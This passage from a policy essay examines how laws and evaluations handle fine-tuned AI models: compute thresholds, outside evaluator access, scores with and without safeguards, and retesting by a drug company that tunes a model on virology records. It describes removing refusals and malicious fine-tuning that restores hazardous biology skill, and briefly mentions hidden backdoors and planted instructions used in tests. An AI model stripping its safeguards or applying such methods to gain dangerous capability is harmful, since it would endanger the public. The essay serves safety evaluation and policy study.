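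Cooley also reports that the amendments removed a separate provision on knowledge distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The removal matters because distillation can make a model considerably more capable with little computing. New York may still settle some of the open questions about modifiers. Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to write rules and enforce the law.

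### The separate threshold in SB 1047

California had earlier nearly adopted a threshold specifically for modified models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of such a model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible for the modified version, and its safety protocol would have had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications.

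For a model trained with just over $10^{26}$ operations, this threshold was 30% of the original training compute, close to the EU's third. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, it would have been 3%, whereas the EU's threshold rises with the original model's training compute. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights, so connecting a model to a searchable archive would not have counted.

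Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. That is a good argument against relying on computing power. Yet SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and has no separate rule for modified models. SB 53 is also less flexible in one respect. According to the California Legislature's summary of one draft of SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year, with a new board's approval, whereas under SB 53 the Department of Technology only recommends changes.

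| Law | Threshold | How fine-tuning counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | A third of the original training | The modifier's own training only | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53, California | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Added to the original run | Approved September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Added to the original run | In effect from January 2027 |
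| SB 1047, California | $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and over $10 million | Separately, if the original was covered | Vetoed September 2024 |

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so the total for one violation could exceed California's maximum on the fifth day. The bill's effect on modifiers would depend on whom it treats as a developer and whether a base model's training counts towards the modifier's total. These definitions would also matter in California, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state's Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with federal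 ones where that suits SB 53's purposes.

### A protein model and a coding model

The protein models trained without viral data make a useful test case for a compute threshold. For many language models, the European Commission suggests estimating training compute as

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Applied to the largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained, with 3 billion parameters and about 315 billion tokens, this gives $6 \times 3 \times 10^{9} \times 315 \times 10^{9}$, or about $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Restoring its ability to guess amino acids in viral proteins took between $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ and $2.4 \times 10^{19}$.

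| Protein model | Original training | Restoring viral performance | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $2.9$ to $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.10% to 0.16% |
| 650 million parameters | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ | $4.1$ to $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.33% to 0.37% |
| 3 billion parameters | $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.4$ to $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.25% to 0.42% |

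At the largest size, the modifier could have trained for about 80 times as long and still used less than a third of the original training. Restoring mutation prediction took even less, between 0.08% and 0.13%. These models are only an illustration, because a model that handles only proteins isn't general-purpose and the EU rule would not apply to it. This exclusion is also a limitation of the rule, since these are the models for which developers have removed viral data as a safeguard.

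By contrast, Composer 2.5, the coding model that Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, exceeds the EU threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the base model. The Decoder reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the computing budget. If the remaining 15% was Moonshot's training of the base model, Cursor used $0.85/0.15$, or about 5.7 times, as much computing power as Moonshot, which is 17 times the threshold. Some of Cursor's computing might not count under the Commission's definitions, but Cursor would exceed the threshold even if only a tenth of it did.

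Cursor might have to do more than provide documentation. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so the last 15 trillion tokens of its training took about $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If all of Moonshot's work was 15% of the total, Composer 2.5 took at least $1.9 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the threshold for presumed systemic risk. On these rough figures, Cursor would have to evaluate the model for systemic risks if the company offers it in the EU and it is still general enough to qualify. This counts in the rule's favour, because Composer's training may well have improved its hacking. The rule works less well for biology, because it would cover a model trained mostly on code but not one trained briefly on a virology laboratory's records.

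The Commission's formula helps explain why. A modifier normally keeps the number of parameters the same, so for ordinary training on text the ratio reduces to

$$\frac{C_{\text{mod}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} \approx \frac{6PD_{\text{mod}}}{6PD_{\text{orig}}} = \frac{D_{\text{mod}}}{D_{\text{orig}}}$$

In effect, the rule depends on whether the modifier trained on a third as much text as the original developer. Suppose a company has 2 billion tokens of laboratory records, equivalent to many thousands of books. If it fine-tuned a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, making ten passes through the records, the ratio would be 0.13%. Reaching a third would take 2,500 passes. The ratio would be the same whether the records described cosmetics or dangerous viruses.

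### Why regulators still use computing power

The European Commission accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but uses it mainly for practical reasons. It considers a complete list of relevant capabilities unworkable, whereas training compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily, usually before training begins. It made the modifier's threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would have treated people who modify large models more harshly.

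California's lawmakers had similar concerns. From 1 January 2027, when the Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 each year, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers would struggle to tell in advance whether they will meet a threshold based on test scores, because a company can't know how much its records will improve a model until it has trained on them.

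These reasons make sense for deciding which original developers to regulate, since a large training run is expensive, planned long in advance and likely to produce a capable model. They are much weaker for modifiers, who start from a model that already has most of its abilities. The Commission's method also doesn't count the computing used to train a stronger model for distillation. Because the one-third test applies to each modifier's own training, three companies could each add 30% to the same model in turn, nearly doubling its total training, without any of them becoming a provider.

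Neither regulator treats its threshold as permanent. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws. The Commission expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more computing power, and may later use benchmarks to help decide which models are general-purpose. Extending benchmarks to modified models could catch a short training run that added a dangerous skill, but only if someone had to run the test after the training.

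## Proposals for testing customized models

Suppose a drug company has spent twelve years looking for antiviral medicines. Its unpublished records describe thousands of failed experiments with viruses and what its scientists changed to make the next ones work. The company downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on these records so new staff can ask it why an experiment went wrong. The training run is far below the EU's one-third threshold, so probably no law requires anyone to check whether the model could now help someone grow a dangerous virus.

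If this company's model had the invented scores from the earlier example, it would score 40% as released, 55% without its refusals, 62% after tuning on the best public data and 74% after tuning on the company's own records. Only the last score exceeds the example's danger threshold of 70%. The model's developer, an outside evaluator or the drug company could try to measure the final 12-point gain. Alternatively, the developer could assume later gains and set its own limit below 70%.

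### Worst-case tuning by the developer

Only the developer can decide not to publish a model's weights. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall them, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, and users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. One thorough test before release also serves everyone who later downloads the model. Together, these reasons are the best argument for making malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, a standard part of testing before release.

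OpenAI's rivals did not have to follow its example, however. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, the drug company could have used one of those models. METR and other outsiders reviewed OpenAI's method, but METR's review did not cover the release decision, so Transformer is partly right to complain that OpenAI made that decision without external oversight.

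A worst-case model is a hazard because someone could steal its weights or the data used to train it. If the original model is open, stolen weights would help a capable attacker less, since the attacker could fine-tune the published version anyway. The dataset is probably more useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the scarcest thing an attacker needs, and a developer that has paid experts to assemble it has already done the hardest part of the attacker's work. Deleting the weights after the test therefore removes only some of the danger.

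The developer still lacks the drug company's records, but it could use a stand-in, such as a shared public dataset of failed experiments with harmless organisms. Several developers could then run the same test and compare results. A public dataset made from hazardous records would also be available to attackers, so the public version would have to come from a related field.

The evidence on neighbouring fields is mixed. In the protein experiments, training on harmless measurements restored part of the largest filtered model's skill with viral proteins, so a harmless stand-in can be informative. But training on one family of viruses did little to improve skill with another. And when O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on *false* biology, scores often went up, so a stand-in can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A developer that saw a seven-point gain from a stand-in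 could not tell from that number alone whether the drug company would gain three points or nineteen.

### Fine-tuning access for outside evaluators

A developer that tests its own model also wants to release it, so it has more reason than an outside evaluator to hope for a low score. But outside evaluators often have too little access to the model to produce a trustworthy score. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) sorts the possible arrangements into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

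| Level | Added access to the model | Added information, in part | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompting before release, including helpful-only versions and versions without safety filters | Topics left out of the training data; list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data; the probabilities behind each word | How the company ran its own evaluations | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
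| 3 | Full view of internal activity; fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Cases where release depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods, though they say the Code is open to interpretation. Practice has sometimes fallen short of even the first level. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that level 2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. Some companies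 have already let outsiders fine-tune on custom data. At the time, no outside evaluator had tried level 3 on a closed model.

When an open-weight model is released, everyone gets the model access that level 3 provides. Evaluators who start earlier have a chance to find problems while the developer can still withhold the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that fine-tuning access is especially valuable for models that users will be able to modify.

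Evaluators would already have the list of excluded topics at level 1, and it could make level 2 access much more useful. If the developer of the drug company's model had filtered out virology, evaluators could then tune the model on virology and measure how much of the capability returned. OpenAI's gpt-oss study did not include this experiment. Finding the right data would take longer than the tuning. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours of computing for their four attacks, so the tuning would fit easily into 20 business days.

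Companies have other worries about giving evaluators access. The probabilities behind a model's words can reveal details of its design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices, with temporary accounts and a record of everything they open. They also accept that this takes up the time of staff who may be busy getting the same model ready for release. A company under commercial pressure will therefore be tempted to offer a week of prompting instead.

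The harder objection is that evaluators can only use custom data that they have. Level 3 access would let them inspect every number inside the model, but not the drug company's archive. They might do slightly better than the developer's 62% with a new method or a better public dataset, but they have no more right to private records than the developer does. However, a drug company might lend its records to a neutral evaluator under contract, even if it would never lend them to an AI company that also sells to its competitors.

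### Scores with and without safeguards

Fine-tuning access does little for the public if the results stay private. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose that companies test each model both without safeguards, so that it refuses nothing, and in the form users receive, and report both results. The first score estimates what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards. The second, together with the refusal rate, indicates whether the safeguards work.

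Testing a model only with its safeguards or only without them is not enough, because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still be highly skilled, and one that complies may lack the skill to do harm. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, they found that Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had published only results for a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models, without saying how often that version refused. OpenAI had published both kinds of results for its o1 model. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them no other versions.

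The paper sets out what a reader could conclude from each pair of results:

| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to offer as a service or as open weights | May be safe to release, but later models need better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe as a restricted service; not as open weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

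The reasoning behind the top-left cell fails for the drug company. Bowen and colleagues argue that a model without dangerous skills stays safe even if someone gets past its refusals. This follows if the person only removes the refusals, but not if a company adds twelve years of records. With the invented figures, the developer would publish 40% and 55%, both well under 70%, and a reader would put the model in the safest cell. Bowen and colleagues warn that no test is certain to reveal everything a model can do, but they are concerned with hidden skill and better prompting.

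It would help if developers also reported a third score, measured after fine-tuning on data relevant to the hazard, and described that data. In this case the third score would be 62%. The drug company could see from the extra seven points that training on this kind of text still improved the model, which is a reason to test its own version. Some developers will object that publishing the figure would also help attackers choose which models are worth the effort. Bowen and colleagues already allow for this by proposing that, where full publication is unsafe, a company could report only whether the model crossed a threshold and give the details to a government body.

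### Retesting by the deployer

The drug company has the finished model, the records used to fine-tune it and a list of the people who will use it, so it is the only party that can test the model rather than guess at its capabilities. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, also treats this as part of a trade-off. A company that runs an open model on its own machines keeps its data private but takes on work that a hosted provider might have done, such as controlling access, monitoring use and adding safeguards.

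Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for such companies in October 2026, which Scovetta (2026) announced on Microsoft's behalf in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports that the guidance sorts the dangers into 30 types under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. The guidance tells companies to check a cryptographic signature on the model file to establish where the model came from before they test how it behaves. Someone may have altered the model on its way from the developer, and tests might never reveal a hidden backdoor.

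That advice is sensible, but it addresses a different problem. Markovic reports the warning that fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact. The drug company's problem is that fine-tuning may improve the model's performance in a subject where improvement is dangerous.

The guidance comes with a suite of tests called Model Risk Bench. Scale AI writes that Nvidia and its partners released it alongside the October paper, but IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates Nvidia's announcement to 1 December. According to IT之家, the suite combines definitions of risks, ways to measure them and training methods to reduce them. A company assesses a model's abilities and risks when choosing it, trains it to be safer, then retests its behavior to see whether the training worked. Cisco contributed tools for tasks such as protecting personal information,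 and the start-up Goodfire is working with Nvidia on monitors meant to detect harmful intent in a model's internal activity.

So the suite does involve a second test after training, but neither account mentions a test of whether training has made a model better at something hazardous. Scale AI's tests in four of the guidance's risk areas measure what a model tends to do, which suggests that attention has gone there instead. Besides testing dangerous requests and profiling, Scale planted instructions meant to make Nemotron 3.5 Bolt waste tokens. The model ignored 47% of them before safety training and 93% after. Another test checked whether Nemotron 3.5 Lightning would point out that a question lacked a necessary fact, which it did 86% of the time when it reasoned at length and 37% when it didn't.

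Scale did run general capability tests as well, but only to make sure that safety training had done no damage. With $s$ for the score on such a test and $\varepsilon$ for a small allowance, the model passes if

$$s_{\text{after}} \;\geq\; s_{\text{before}} - \varepsilon$$

A model that gained 30 points would pass. To catch the drug company's problem, someone would have to run a hazardous-biology test before and after fine-tuning and flag the model if $s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}$ exceeds some limit. This is the same subtraction with the sign reversed, so it's a little odd that a workflow built around testing twice appears to omit it.

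The web-searching research agent that Scale trained from Lightning is a good candidate for such a test. OpenAI found that most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from giving it a browser and removing its refusals. Scale's announcement gives no score for dangerous biology. The agent may well be harmless, but readers can't tell from the published numbers.

### What retesting would cost

Small firms can't afford a full evaluation with hired experts. But most of the expense is in writing the tests, and anyone can now run the WMDP questions for the price of some computing time. Removing a model's refusals so that they don't lower the score is also cheap, as the experiment on Kimi K2.5 showed. If developers supplied a hazard test with each open model, a small firm could run it in a day or two.

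A rule based on the field of the data would require a retest only after training on subjects such as virology, toxicology or software flaws, so most firms would not need one. Suppose 1,000 companies customize a model, 30 of them use data from those fields, and a proper test costs $20,000. Testing all of them would cost $20 million, while testing only the 30 would cost $600,000. Unlike the EU's rule, this one would treat records about viruses differently from records about cosmetics.

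Somebody has to decide which field an archive belongs to, and a company that wants to avoid the test has a reason to choose a harmless one. A deployer could do a first sort by running a keyword filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* on its own machines, without showing the files to anyone. The drug company's archive would trigger the filter immediately.

The filter would miss some important cases. It would not have flagged the measurements of ordinary proteins that restored part of a model's skill with viral proteins. Cursor's coding tasks did not teach hacking, but they rewarded reverse engineering. Triggering tests based on the field focuses a limited testing budget where gains are most likely, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a model is safe.

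Even an honest company has a stake in the test results, because it has paid for the model and its managers would be evaluating their own project. A few published audits of companies that had already tested their own models would show whether self-reported scores can be trusted.

### Limits set below the danger level

A developer can account for private fine-tuning data it cannot see by building a safety margin into its danger threshold. If the threshold is $T$ and the developer expects later fine-tuning to raise a model's score by up to $m$, it treats the model as dangerous once its score reaches $T - m$. Deployers don't have to share their data or pay for tests, but the method depends on how well the developer estimates $m$.

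Tom Davidson and three co-authors made an early attempt to measure such gains in a 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better or picking the best of several answers, and converted each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*. If $P(C)$ is the performance of a model trained with computing power $C$, the gain is the number $k$ for which

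$$P_{\text{with technique}}(C) = P(kC)$$

Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Those figures describe the models and methods of 2023, so they are not a sound basis for setting a margin today. The paper's lasting contribution is its argument that cheap improvements to a model will continue for years after it is tested.

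The first company frameworks used similar units. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months, to keep up with progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, slightly more than the interval between tests. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind planned tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. These are early versions, and companies can revise such documents at any time.

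Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. The study assesses them against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where safety margins are routine. An engineer can design a bridge for several times its expected load because that load is roughly known, but an AI developer that wants a similar margin has to guess how private fine-tuning data it has never seen will affect a model's capabilities.

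The early margins don't suit the drug company for two reasons. First, they covered the months until the developer's next test, but a developer can't add safeguards to weights that people have already downloaded, so the margin on an open model has to last as long as anyone keeps using it. Second, they were measured in training compute, which works for skills that a bigger model would have picked up anyway. No amount of extra training on the public web would have taught Mistral-7B about the 24 companies that IBM's researchers made up, so no value of $k$ can account for facts like those.

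A better basis would be a handful of real archives. Several companies could tune the same model on their own records, then on a public stand-in, and report only the scores. The share of the real gain that the stand-in reveals is

$$r = \frac{S_{\text{stand-in}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{private}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

If the best public data stood in for the drug company's data, $r$ would be 7 divided by 19, or 0.37, with both gains measured from the 55% scored by the version without refusals. A developer that found similar ratios elsewhere could multiply its stand-in gains by about 2.7. It would then expect some deployers to raise this model's score to 74%, and would know before release that a five-point margin was too small.

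The companies that volunteer for such a study would probably be those with the least sensitive records, and the danger depends on the largest gain anyone can get, which a small sample is likely to miss. The study would still be a better basis for the margin than picking a round number. A margin also harms people who had nothing to do with the risk. If the developer withholds its model because of what a virology archive might add, a hospital that wanted to summarise patient letters can't use it either. A developer that faces both that complaint and a competitor with no margin will be under constant pressure to choose a smaller $m$.

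### A test on the drug company's premises

The company's lawyers will not let its records leave the building, but evaluators can run the test there. Charnock and colleagues describe how other industries protect secrets during inspections, with supervised reading rooms, escorts, background checks on inspectors and a ban on outside wireless connections. Their examples include medicines regulators, so a drug company would already be familiar with such measures. They had an AI developer's secrets in mind, but the same measures would protect a deployer's just as well.

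Before training, the company would run a hazard test on the downloaded model, with and without its refusals. After training, it would copy the tuned model to a machine with no network connection, remove the copy's refusals and run the test again. This last step is easy to skip, but without it the company could underestimate the effect of training. A tuned model that still refuses most questions about viruses might score 45%, which would lead the company to conclude that twelve years of records had made almost no difference, even though the copy without refusals scores 74%. That copy is dangerous, so the company should delete it the same day.

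The evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a test is no longer useful once someone has trained a model on them. They could bring the questions on the isolated machine, then take it away or wipe it afterwards. Secure enclaves are a technical version of this arrangement, in which neither side can see what the other has put in. Charnock and colleagues consider them promising but still awkward, partly because everyone has to be online at the same time.

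A public test might not ask about the things that the archive teaches. The company's scientists could write extra questions from their most recent experiments, provided they keep those experiments out of the training data. Cursor failed to do this with Grok 4.5, when an old copy of its own code slipped into the training set and spoiled the result. The test also needs to be long. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

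$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions and a score of 74%, the standard error is 4.4 points, so the company couldn't be confident that the model's true score was above the 70% line. Halving the error takes 400 questions. Writing several hundred good questions about its own specialty may be the only part of the job a small firm can't afford, in which case it would have to use a public test and a wider margin.

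If the result holds up, letting the antiviral team use the model adds less risk than the company might infer from the score, because the team can already read every record that went into it. It still adds some risk, since a junior employee who could never have pieced together twelve years of failures can now ask the model. The risk rises much more if the company opens the model to all its staff, lends it to a partner or, like the start-up in METR's footnote, publishes the weights. The company would learn what the model can do from a retest triggered by the field of the data. It should then do a second check before anyone outside the original team gets access, using the score it already has to decide.
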